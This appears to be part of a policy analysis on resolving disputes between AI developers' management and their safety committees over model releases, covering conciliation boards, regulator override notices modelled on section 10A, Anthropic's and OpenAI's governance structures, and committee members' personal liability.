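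A second vote takes almost no effort, but it weakens the veto, since two members out of five could force a release. A legislature could instead require a larger majority of the full board to override the committee. On a board of seven, a two-thirds majority means five votes, so three directors could keep a refusal in force.

Independent directors know the company and can meet within days, but they share responsibility for its finances. A company may also have too few of them, as the overlap between OpenAI's two boards shows.

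A neutral expert is most useful if the dispute is about evidence, such as whether a repair works. British construction law offers a well-tested example. Under the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, either party to a construction contract can refer a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide, plus up to 14 more if the referring party agrees. Both sides must comply with the decision unless a court, an arbitrator or a later agreement changes it. Researchers at King's College London have counted roughly 2,000 referrals a year.

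But waiting 28 days would cost the developer in the worked case $560 million. Also, a builder can repay money if a court later disagrees with the adjudicator, but a developer can't undo an attack that its model made possible. An expert deciding on a model release therefore needs a shorter deadline and should refuse permission if the evidence is still unclear at the deadline.

A regulator can compare the model with other developers' models, which an in-house committee can't do. But the regulator may not have the staff to decide quickly, and the law must specify in advance whether a failure to respond counts as approval or refusal.

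Judges are better at deciding whether the committee followed its rules than whether a model is safe. Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian for a company whose directors are deadlocked, but only if the shareholders can't end the deadlock and it threatens the business with irreparable injury. A dispute over a single release would rarely meet those conditions.

### The German conciliation board

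German labour law has the most developed procedure for this kind of deadlock. Employees can elect a works council, and section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to get the council's consent on listed matters, including working hours, workplace health rules and technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the employer goes ahead without consent, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. So by default nothing changes, even when the employer is in a hurry, although the courts make an exception for genuine emergencies.

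If the two sides can't agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation board under section 76:

1. Each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose an impartial chair, often a labour judge.
2. If they can't agree on a chair or on the number of members, the labour court decides for them.
3. The board hears both sides and votes without the chair.
4. If there is no majority, the members discuss the matter again and hold a second vote, in which the chair takes part.
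5. The board's decision replaces the agreement that the two sides failed to reach.

Neither side can block the board by appointing nobody or failing to attend, because the chair and the remaining members then decide without it. Disputing the board's jurisdiction doesn't help much either, because the court will appoint a chair unless the board obviously lacks jurisdiction, and the board then examines the question itself. Either side has two weeks to argue in court that the board exceeded its discretion.

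The board must act without delay, but the Act sets no deadline for its decision. The court that appoints the chair should rule within two weeks of the application and must rule within four. An appeal can add several more weeks. Some boards finish in a day, while others need several sessions over months.

Germany has no official count of these cases, because most boards are private bodies formed for a single dispute. Surveys suggest that only a minority of works councils use a board in a given year. The procedure probably affects many more negotiations, since each side knows that the other could call a board. The employer also has to pay for the board, including the chair's fee, which is another reason to settle.

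A law on AI could copy the equal membership, the chair's deciding vote and the rule on absent members. It could also copy the Act's option of a standing board, so that nobody has to find a chair during a dispute.

Other parts would be harder to copy. Two sides arguing over whether a shift should end at six or seven can settle on half past six, but there is no such compromise on whether a safeguard works. A chair who is used to splitting the difference might approve a release with half the necessary protections. Limited access is sometimes a sensible compromise, but the board should choose it only if it reduces the danger.

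The German board must weigh the interests of the business and its employees. Most victims of a cyberattack aided by an AI model would be outside the company, so a statute on AI would have to require the board to consider the public too. A mistaken release could also be much harder to correct than a bad shift plan, especially if the model's weights are open.

Finding a chair would be difficult too. A labour judge can understand a shift plan, but few people both understand frontier models and have no ties to a developer. German law already addresses part of this problem. Since 2021, section 80 of the Act has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the use of AI.

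Employees elect the works council, and the employer can't replace it. If a company picks the members of its own safety committee, it can choose people who rarely object, and then few disputes will reach a conciliation board.

### Replacing the people who disagree

Whoever controls the appointments can replace one side instead of settling the dispute. Management might try to change the committee, as in the previous section, or the directors might dismiss the chief executive.

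OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, those who forced his return within days included Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor) and employees who held valuable equity in the company.

According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the independent review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The dispute was therefore not over a release. The reviewers found that the board had acted in haste and had not given Altman a chance to respond. They concluded that it had the discretion to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it.

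OpenAI did not publish the full review. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Safety may therefore have contributed to the loss of trust, but even by her account the board was not trying to stop a particular model.

The episode still suggests that dismissal is a poor way to end a deadlock over a release. Dismissal turns a disagreement about one model into a fight over the whole company, in which employees and investors have much more at stake than a few weeks' delay.

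### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gives an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over its board. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a planned gradual increase in the number of these directors, who are now meant to fill a majority of the board's seats. The trust itself has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company and advise its board and leadership on critical decisions.

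Anthropic's trust has limited control over the board. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold a majority of the shareholder vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee, and one of them, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, has a seat on it.

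Suppose the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to release a model and the three directors elected by the trust object. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss him. Replacing its own three directors would not help, because they already agree with the trust. If the three directors elected by shareholders support the release, the seventh director decides. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, similarly told La Nación that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board.

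An empty board seat could produce a tie. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a rule that let the chief executive break ties, which would allow him to decide this dispute himself. The rule may have changed, since loops expected Anthropic to amend its certificate of incorporation again before the share offering. The trust may not be permanent either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule it.

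None of the published accounts of the prospectus identifies a rule on who makes the final decision on a release. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which covers the final version, describes the trust as appointing directors and giving advice, while the board sets strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) claims that the trust can stop company decisions, but the other accounts mention no such power. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company's business, so a majority of directors could presumably forbid a launch. They would have to know about the problem and vote before the launch date.

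The prospectus includes a deadlock rule for the single share that gives the founders their majority. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it. Libnanews reports that if they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The rule produces a result whenever enough shareholders take part, but it applies to matters such as electing directors, not to model releases.

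### The worked case under two procedures

Five days before the planned launch (day −5), the committee refuses the release until engineers have repaired the bypass, which will take 30 days. Management wants to launch on day 0 and rely on monitoring to catch attackers. The table compares sending the dispute to a neutral expert from an agreed list with sending it to a conciliation board that has no chair yet and follows the German time limits. The model stays unreleased until the expert or the board decides.

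| Day | Neutral expert | Conciliation board |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | The committee refuses the release. | The committee refuses the release. |
| −4 | Management refers the dispute, and the expert starts work. | Each side names two members, but they can't agree on a chair. |
| −3 | The expert reproduces the bypass and starts testing the monitoring. | Management asks the court to appoint a chair. |
| 3 | The expert allows access for 200 vetted customers and makes everyone else wait for the repair. | The court is still considering the application. |
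| 4 | The vetted customers get access. | |
| 11 | | The court appoints a chair. |
| 13 | | The board ties 2–2, then chooses the same limited release with the chair's vote. |
| 14 | | The vetted customers get access. |
| 25 | Engineers finish the repair. | Engineers finish the repair. |
| 27 | After two days of tests, the model goes on general release. | After two days of tests, the model goes on general release. |

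If limited access halves the daily loss to $10 million, the delay costs $310 million with the expert and $410 million with the board, compared with $540 million under a veto without limited access.

The board is slower mainly because it has no chair until the court appoints one. A standing board could have met on day −3. If the court took the full four weeks, this board would get its chair on day 25, after engineers had finished the repair and there was nothing left to decide.

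Whether management can release the model during the dispute matters even more than the choice of procedure. If it could, everyone would have access from day 0, three days before even the expert reached a decision.

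## Notice to a regulator when management overrides the committee

With an override notice, management keeps the final decision but cannot hide the committee's disagreement from the regulator. An outside expert or a conciliation board, by contrast, can take the decision away from management.

### What the law would have to specify

The definition of an override needs the most care, because management could look for a way to get the same result without one. It should cover these cases:

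- Management goes ahead with a release, or another event that needs review, against the committee's decision or advice.
- Management goes ahead before the committee has finished its review.
- Management breaks a condition of an approval, for example by admitting 2,000 customers instead of 200.
- Management treats an event as outside the committee's authority after the committee has claimed it.
- The company removes or replaces a member, or cuts the committee's powers or budget, while a review is open.

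Without the second case, management could avoid a notice by launching the day before the committee votes. The last case will sometimes require notice of an innocent change, such as a member leaving because of illness, but a short notice is a small burden.

The chief executive should sign the notice, because they made the decision to override the committee, and send a copy to the committee's chair. If the chair doesn't receive a copy, the chair should have to report the override to the regulator. The notice should include the committee's decision and votes, management's reasons, the test results in dispute, the safeguards in place, the release date and who will get access. At a minimum, the regulator should be able to demand documents and question staff. A stronger law would also let it ask a court to stop the release.

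### How section 10A works

American auditors, the outside accounting firms that check companies' accounts, have had a similar duty since 1996. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act requires them to report certain illegal acts to the company's leaders and, if the leaders do nothing, makes sure that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) finds out. JD Supra's *Understand the Auditor's Reporting Provision* notes that the section is commonly known as "reporting up and reporting out". The text in the U.S. Code sets out these steps:

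1. The auditor learns of information suggesting that the company has or may have broken the law. It must work out whether an illegal act is likely and how it could affect the accounts.
2. The auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, knows too. It can skip this step if the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The auditor reports directly to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, neither management nor the board has arranged a timely and appropriate remedy, and the auditor expects this failure to justify its resignation or a departure from its standard audit report.
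4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it must either resign or send its own report to the SEC within one more business day.

An auditor that resigns at the last step must still send the SEC its report by the same deadline. If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the SEC should therefore hear about it by Wednesday. However, an auditor that leaves before the third step appears to avoid the duty to report.

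The duty to investigate starts much earlier than the duty to tell the SEC. According to Skadden (2007), a possible illegal act is enough to trigger an investigation, even if it has no material effect on the accounts. A report to the SEC is required only if all three conditions in the third step are met.

The section also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over any finding, conclusion or statement in a report it sends to the SEC under these rules. An executive accused of fraud in such a report, for example, could not sue the auditor for defamation. The protection doesn't cover the earlier report to the board, and investors can still sue over a careless audit. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to report, along with anyone else who caused the failure.

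A law on AI could copy the fallback report and the protection from lawsuits, but it would need a different trigger. Section 10A applies only to illegal acts, and management does not break the law by ignoring a committee that can only advise. The disagreement itself should therefore trigger the notice. A written refusal followed by a release is also easier to recognise than a probable fraud.

### Why auditors file so few reports

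The SEC received only six reports in the first four years, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) review *Securities Exchange Act* (2000). A second GAO review, *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), put the total at 29 by May 2003, or about four a year among thousands of listed companies. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2014) gave an average of about five a year over 15 years.

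The few reports were useful to the SEC. By May 2003, it had taken action against eight of the 29 companies and was investigating another ten. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem after talking to the agency.

The most favourable explanation for the low numbers is that the threat of a report is usually enough to make companies correct illegal acts. The accountants' professional body told GAO that management or the board usually corrects an illegal act once the auditor points it out. The SEC wrote that the duty to report gives auditors more leverage over management.

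Auditors might also avoid filing reports that the law requires. SEC officials suggested that some auditors decide a report isn't necessary, but the professional body rejected this explanation. By the end of 1999 the SEC had found seven more cases in which an auditor might have had to report. It saw no sign of a reportable illegal act in four, but the other three became enforcement cases. By May 2003 it had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report. In five of these, the auditors agreed to suspensions of one to ten years.

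The narrow wording must account for some of the shortage too. The SEC itself describes the reporting threshold as high.

The counts can't show which explanation matters most, because there is no report whether management quietly fixes a problem or the auditor quietly ignores it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) provide some indirect evidence against relying on deterrence alone. They studied all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection depended on employees, the media and industry regulators, among others, rather than on auditors, investors or the SEC. But some auditors may have missed the frauds instead of hiding them.

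More recent figures are hard to get. Francine (2012), a journalist, asked the SEC how many reports it received each year from 2007 to 2011. The SEC refused to say because the reports are confidential investigative records. It also found no record of any action in those years against an auditor for failing to report. A law on AI should keep individual notices confidential but require the regulator to publish how many it receives and how many lead to action.

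### Two duties with other triggers

Under section 46.113 of the federal rules on human research, a research ethics board that suspends or ends its approval of a study must promptly report this to the researcher, the institution's officials and the head of the federal agency concerned. Government guidance suggests reporting a serious incident within days and a less serious one within a few weeks.

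A similar rule for AI would require a notice whenever the committee refuses a release, whether or not management complies. The regulator would learn about dangerous models that never reached the market, and it could follow a dispute before management decided. But it would also receive more notices, and a committee might hesitate to refuse a release if every refusal involved the government.

Under part 205 of title 17 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a lawyer who represents a listed company before the SEC must report evidence of a material violation to the company's chief legal officer. If there is no appropriate response, the lawyer must report it to the audit committee, other independent directors or the full board. The lawyer may tell the SEC in certain cases but doesn't have to. In 2002 the SEC proposed requiring some lawyers to withdraw and notify it when a board ignored them. Many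 lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them, and the SEC never adopted the proposal.

| Duty | Trigger | Who must report | Final recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | An uncorrected illegal act with a material effect on the accounts | The company, then its auditor | SEC | One business day each |
| Research suspension | The ethics board withdraws its approval | The ethics board | The federal agency concerned | "Promptly" |
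| Lawyers' rule | Evidence of a material violation | The lawyer | The company's directors | A reasonable time for a response, then the next level |
| Proposed override notice | Management overrides the safety committee | The chief executive, then the committee's chair | A regulator chosen by law | Before release |

The lawyers' rule would add little for a safety committee of board members, since the directors already know about the dispute. It could help a committee of employees, whose objections might otherwise go no further than the chief executive.

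### Notice before or after release

A notice before release gives the regulator a chance to prevent harm, while a later one can at best limit it.

Suppose that in the worked case the repair takes 30 days and ends 25 days after launch. The expected harm over those 25 days is $500 million, spread evenly. The regulator needs three days to respond and has a 20% chance of getting access suspended until the repair is finished. These assumptions give the following results for a model on the developer's servers.

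| Day of notice | Earliest suspension | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Day 0 | $100 million |
| 1 | Day 4 | $84 million |

The early notice is worth only $16 million more than the late one, because most of the harm would come after the late notice. But a regulator would probably be slower to act against a model that customers already depend on. If launch cut the regulator's chance of success to 10%, the late notice would avoid $42 million of harm, and the early one would be worth $58 million more. If the model's weights were open, the late notice would avoid almost no harm.

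As under comply-or-explain, three days' notice costs the developer nothing if management decides by day −3. If management waited until day −1, the developer could not release the model before day 2 and would lose $40 million. That seems acceptable for an ordinary release. An open-weight release needs a longer notice period, perhaps ten days, so that the regulator can repeat the important tests.

The deadline should run in calendar days or hours, not business days. If day −3 were a Friday, section 10A's timetable would give the company until Monday, the day of the launch, and the chair until Tuesday. The law can avoid this by forbidding the release until three days after the regulator receives a complete notice. A chief executive who sent the notice late, or not at all, could not then lawfully launch on time.

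### Who could receive the notice today

Several American agencies could receive a notice, but each lacks either expertise or authority. California's Office of Emergency Services already receives reports under SB 53, and New York's amended RAISE Act provides for an office within its Department of Financial Services. Neither agency can stop a release on its own. California's attorney general can sue, but would need technical help to judge a disputed test.

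In the federal government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows how to test frontier models but relies on voluntary cooperation. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau has shown it can act quickly, though on doubtful legal authority. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require a related kind of report, with outside evaluators telling Commerce about imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The SEC could receive notices from listed developers, but its expertise is in protecting investors.

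A regulator that can't stop a release can still use a notice to warn hospitals or banks about a risk, compare developers, and keep evidence for a later lawsuit. Its officials also have a reason to take the notice seriously, since if an attack followed, they would have to explain why they hadn't acted. However, management will stop worrying about notices if nobody responds to them.

The regulator should be able to manage the workload. If ten developers each had 15 full reviews a year and management overrode the committee in one out of ten, the regulator would receive 15 notices a year. A small technical team could read them all if it was available at short notice.

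Keeping the regulator interested may be harder. In 2003 the SEC said it was developing a computer system to track section 10A reports and other complaints, but in 2011 it said the system was not yet in place. Enforcement also depends on an agency's leadership. Cornerstone Research's *Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* found that SEC accounting and auditing actions fell by 68% in 2025, the first year under a new chair, to a fifth of their annual average over the previous eight years. Sending each notice to both a federal agency and a state attorney general would reduce dependence on any one office but increase the risk of leaks.

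### OpenAI's agreement with California

The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General does not require notice of an override. It requires notice of changes to the SSC's authority or contract, and 21 days' advance notice of changes such as a new mission for the company or a headquarters outside California. If management released a model that the SSC had halted, it would be ignoring the committee's authority without changing it, so none of these duties would clearly apply.

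The attorney general might learn of an override at a regular meeting. Senior people from the company must be available to meet every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must also supply timely information about its operations, which could arguably include an override. But the memorandum doesn't require the SSC's members to attend the meetings, and a model released just after one meeting could be on the market for three months before the next.

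The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the changes that need 21 days' notice. If OpenAI agreed, an amendment could extend that right to overrides and require the SSC's chair to report each override within a day.

### How a notice could fail

Management can avoid an override by persuading the committee not to object, much as it could avoid a public explanation under comply-or-explain. The pressure on the committee will be worse if the company has already announced the launch. Whitehouse (2019) similarly reports that management can gain an advantage over auditors by publishing the company's results before the auditors finish, unless the audit committee is strong.

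Members may also soften their findings without being asked. CFO, a business magazine, reported on research suggesting that the market penalises auditors for doing their job. An auditor who raises too many problems can lose clients, and a committee member could lose a well-paid seat. Requiring notice could make this worse, because a refusal causes management more trouble if the government will hear about an override.

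Requiring a written decision on every covered release, as under comply-or-explain, would also help here. It would help more if the committee kept its drafts and the staff's original risk report, and the regulator could inspect a sample. If staff described a bypass as severe and the committee called it minor, someone would have to explain the difference. Comparing the documents wouldn't help if staff had also learned to soften their reports.

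The law could also give every member a personal duty to send a required notice if they know that the chief executive and the chair have both failed to send it. Management would then need to silence five people instead of one. The law should protect members from dismissal and private lawsuits over an honest report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

Staff also need protection, because they may be the only people who know that management launched a model before the review ended. SB 53 protects employees who assess these risks, but an outside director on the committee is probably not an employee. Money may also help, since Dyck and colleagues found that financial incentives partly explain why employees report fraud. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The same percentages of SB 53's highest penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, which may not persuade someone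 with valuable company stock to report.

Committee members who fear blame might report every small disagreement, making the serious ones harder for the regulator to notice. Requiring a notice only for the listed overrides would prevent most of this, and the form could separate urgent cases from routine ones. Members' personal duty to report should apply only when a required notice is missing, or the regulator could receive several accounts of the same dispute.

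Even a confidential notice could leak, so it should not explain how the bypass works. Officials could instead examine the method on the developer's premises or through a secure system. Section 10A reports are exempt from public-records requests while they count as investigative records, and override notices would need a similar exemption under both state and federal law.

### The worked case with a notice

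Suppose the committee can only advise, and on day −5 it recommends waiting for the 30-day repair. On day −3 the chief executive decides to release the model to everyone on day 0 and notifies the regulator that afternoon. If the regulator cannot stop a release, it has three days to ask questions and warn likely targets before the launch goes ahead.

If the regulator can sue, management has to consider the risk of losing in court. Limiting access to 200 customers until testers have checked the repair on day 27 would cost $10 million a day, or $270 million in total. A full release would cost nothing if the regulator did not act, but $540 million if a court blocked all access until day 27. Fines and damage to its reputation aside, management would choose the limited release only if it thought the chance of a court order was above 50%.

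Even that overstates the pressure on management. If the court blocked the full release but still allowed access for the 200 customers, management would lose the same $270 million it would have lost by limiting access from the start, so it would have little financial reason not to try the full release first.

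## Personal liability of committee members

Committee members face legal risks that depend on how they vote. Shareholders can sue a member for blocking a profitable release. If a member approves a release that does harm, shareholders, victims or the state might sue the member, and in some fields a prosecutor could bring charges.

### How uneven risks affect a vote

Suppose the repair in the worked case takes 30 days, so a veto costs the developer $540 million, and an attack through the bypass would do $5 billion of damage. The veto is then worth its cost if the chance of an attack is above 10.8%.

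The decision that is best for a member personally may not be the right one. Suppose a refusal leads to a shareholder lawsuit that costs the member the equivalent of $50,000 in time and worry, while an approval costs the member $5 million if an attack follows. The member is then better off refusing whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. If approval carried no personal risk, the member would be better off approving even if an attack were almost certain.

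In this example, a member always pays for a refusal but pays for a harmful approval only if an attack happens, so equal penalties wouldn't balance the two risks. The penalty for a harmful approval would have to be about $463,000 to match the 10.8% threshold. No legislature could set penalties that precisely, and most members care about more than money, but a law can at least avoid a very large imbalance.

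Members also face non-legal pressure, and most of it favours approval. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal. The company's chief strategy officer accused the directors of breaching their duties by letting the company die. One director replied that destroying it could be consistent with its mission. The board gave in, although Fried and Reiter find that the directors had no legal duty to protect investors.

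### What Delaware law expects of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and courts find a breach only if a director was grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to act honestly in the company's interest instead of their own.

Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors met these duties and won't replace their decision with its own unless a plaintiff rebuts the presumption. Committee members who read the test file, question the staff and have no conflicts of interest are therefore fairly safe from liability whichever way they vote.

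Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from staff and outside experts. The director must reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. A committee member could rely on a report that a safeguard works, but not if the member knew the testers had left out their worst result.

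Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Lawyers call this exculpation. Delaware adopted the section in 1986, after insurance for directors had become expensive and the state's Supreme Court had found directors grossly negligent for approving a merger at a two-hour meeting. Exculpation doesn't cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law, and shareholders can still ask a court to stop or reverse a decision.

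Under section 145, the company may pay a director's legal costs, settlements and fines if the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was not against the company's interests. If shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company can normally pay only the legal costs, because any damages would go to the company itself. Insurance can cover what the company cannot pay.

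With these protections, outside directors almost never pay anything themselves. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies paid personally. Directors of a frontier developer could be an exception if a disaster bankrupted the company and exhausted its insurance. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The warning concerns the company's own losses, but a bankrupt company could hardly pay its directors' legal bills either.

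### Liability for failed oversight

Directors can also be liable for doing nothing. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, they act in bad faith if they make no real effort to set up a system for monitoring the company, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Exculpation does not protect them, because it does not cover bad faith.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed because the complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring management to report problems. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream.

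A safety committee gives the board a good defense against the claim that it had no oversight system. But it also creates a record of warnings, and a plaintiff could use the minutes to show that members knew about a bypass and did nothing.

These suits rarely succeed, especially if the company hasn't broken a law. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed an oversight claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach thousands of customers, partly because the directors had not allowed the company to violate any law. An AI statute with specific safety duties would make such a claim easier to bring. Even then, insurers might pay instead of the members, as they did when Boeing's directors settled an oversight suit for $237.5 million after two crashes of its 737 Max.

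### Members who are not directors

A committee might include the company's head of safety research or a university scientist with no seat on the board. Section 141(e) protects only directors, and exculpation covers only directors and certain senior officers. Since 2023 Delaware courts have recognised that officers have a duty of oversight within their own area of responsibility, which could apply to a chief safety officer.

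An employee on the committee owes loyalty to the employer, but is more likely to be fired than sued. An outside scientist's duties depend mainly on the contract. The company may indemnify both under section 145, but it must pay legal costs only for directors and officers who win in court. Employees and outside scientists therefore have less protection than directors who cast the same vote. A statute should give everyone on the committee the same protection, or experts without a board seat will have good reason to decline to serve.

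### OpenAI's mission-only clause

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Fried and Reiter note that neither the statute nor the courts give specific guidance on how to strike this balance.

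Section 365 protects a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over how the directors balanced competing interests. In a listed company, that minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A refusal to release a model is therefore already hard to challenge.

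OpenAI's charter goes further. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires it to make directors consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of shareholders "or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Delaware law allows this restriction because section 141(a) lets a charter change the board's powers and duties.

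Suppose OpenAI's directors block the worked-case model and a shareholder sues over the lost $540 million. Under the ordinary rule, the shareholder could argue that the directors gave too little weight to money, but this argument should fail because the charter clause forbids them to give it any. A shareholder would have even less basis for suing Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, who sit only on the nonprofit's board and owe their duties as directors to the nonprofit, its mission and the public.

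The clause still leaves a shareholder some arguments:

- The decision was not about safety or security. OpenAI has not published its definition of these terms, so a court might have to decide whether, say, a model's effect on jobs counts.
- Safety was a pretext, for example because a director wanted to help a rival.
- The directors didn't inform themselves. Exculpation would normally block damages, but not a court order.
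- The nonprofit controls the company and owes duties to the other shareholders. The clause governs the company's board and may not settle this question.

It is also unclear whether directors may consider money as a means to the mission. A director could argue that revenue from a release would pay for safety research, or that a delay would give the market to a less careful developer. If a court accepted these reasons, directors could still use commercial arguments by presenting them as serving the mission.

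The clause could matter more for approvals. A director who knowingly approves a dangerous model to protect sales violates the charter, and a court would probably treat that as bad faith. However, few people could sue, because Section 365 gives the public no claim and shareholders would have to show that the approval hurt the company.

That leaves the attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice says its attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the SSC, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. The group wants them to require written records, made at the time, showing that the SSC considered only the mission. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) had rated OpenAI "potentially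 noncompliant" with the clause, citing the Hugging Face attack among other incidents. But such incidents can't show what the directors had in mind, so the records would be useful.

The memorandum has no terms on members' personal liability. The clause also doesn't remove every financial influence on them. The nonprofit will receive additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. Shareholders can also punish a refusal without suing, by removing directors of the commercial company with a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of its board in any 12 months.

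### Three models from other fields

Under articles 48 to 52 of Directive 2001/83/EC, a European drug manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person, normally someone with a relevant university degree and two years' practical experience. This person checks that each batch was made and tested according to the law and the drug's licence, then certifies the batch in a register. The register must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. National authorities enforce these duties through administrative measures or a professional code, and can suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin.

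An AI law could similarly require a named person to certify every release. It would be clear who was responsible, and a certifier who resigned in protest would halt all releases until the company found a replacement. But the certifier would risk sanctions for certifying too easily and not for refusing too often. This works for medicines because their written specifications limit the grounds for refusal. Without such specifications, a certifier of AI models could refuse almost any release.

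**Medical peer review.** Doctors on hospital committees decide whether a colleague may keep treating patients there. In the 1980s a surgeon in Oregon sued the doctors who had reviewed him, claiming that they wanted to get rid of a competitor. A jury awarded him $650,000 on his antitrust claims, which the judge tripled as the law required. Congress responded with the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, which protects reviewers from most damages claims if they:

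1. reasonably believed that their action would further the quality of care
2. made a reasonable effort to find out the facts
3. gave the doctor adequate notice and a fair hearing
4. reasonably believed that the facts justified the action.

Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. The Act also protects reviewers who formally decide against taking action, so it doesn't favour one outcome. Immunity may not be enough to make reviewers strict, though. In 1995 federal inspectors found that about three quarters of American hospitals had reported no sanctions to the national data bank in more than three years.

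**Responsible corporate officers.** American prosecutors can win a conviction for shipping adulterated food or drugs without proving intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors had twice found signs of rodents in one of its warehouses. Park had delegated the cleaning to others, but he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not. The trial court fined him $250. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors accepted that the men had not known the eggs were contaminated.

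An officer who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. If an AI law adopted this rule, members of an advisory committee could usually escape conviction, while those with a binding veto could not. Experts might then prefer to serve on advisory committees.

### Does liability make people more careful?

Supporters of personal liability argue that people read a file more closely if they may have to pay for a mistake. Some evidence comes from Nevada, which gives directors unusually strong protection from lawsuits. *What Happens in Nevada?* (Barzuza and Smith, 2014) found that companies incorporated there were 30% to 40% more likely to have to correct their published accounts. However, this may be because careless companies chose Nevada, rather than because weak liability made companies careless.

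Opponents of personal liability expect refusals, resignations and reports that members commission mainly to protect themselves. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue over their treatment but their families could. Hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care when the patient couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to health. This suggests that at least some of the extra care that lawsuits encourage is defensive.

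Liability can also discourage people from serving. Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2021) found that a 2013 Indian law that increased independent directors' personal liability deterred them from joining boards, especially at companies with high legal risk. An AI developer would also carry high legal risk, and the experts it needs are already scarce.

None of this research concerns AI, and military doctors make far more decisions than a safety committee does. Still, the evidence against heavy liability for honest mistakes is stronger than the evidence for it.

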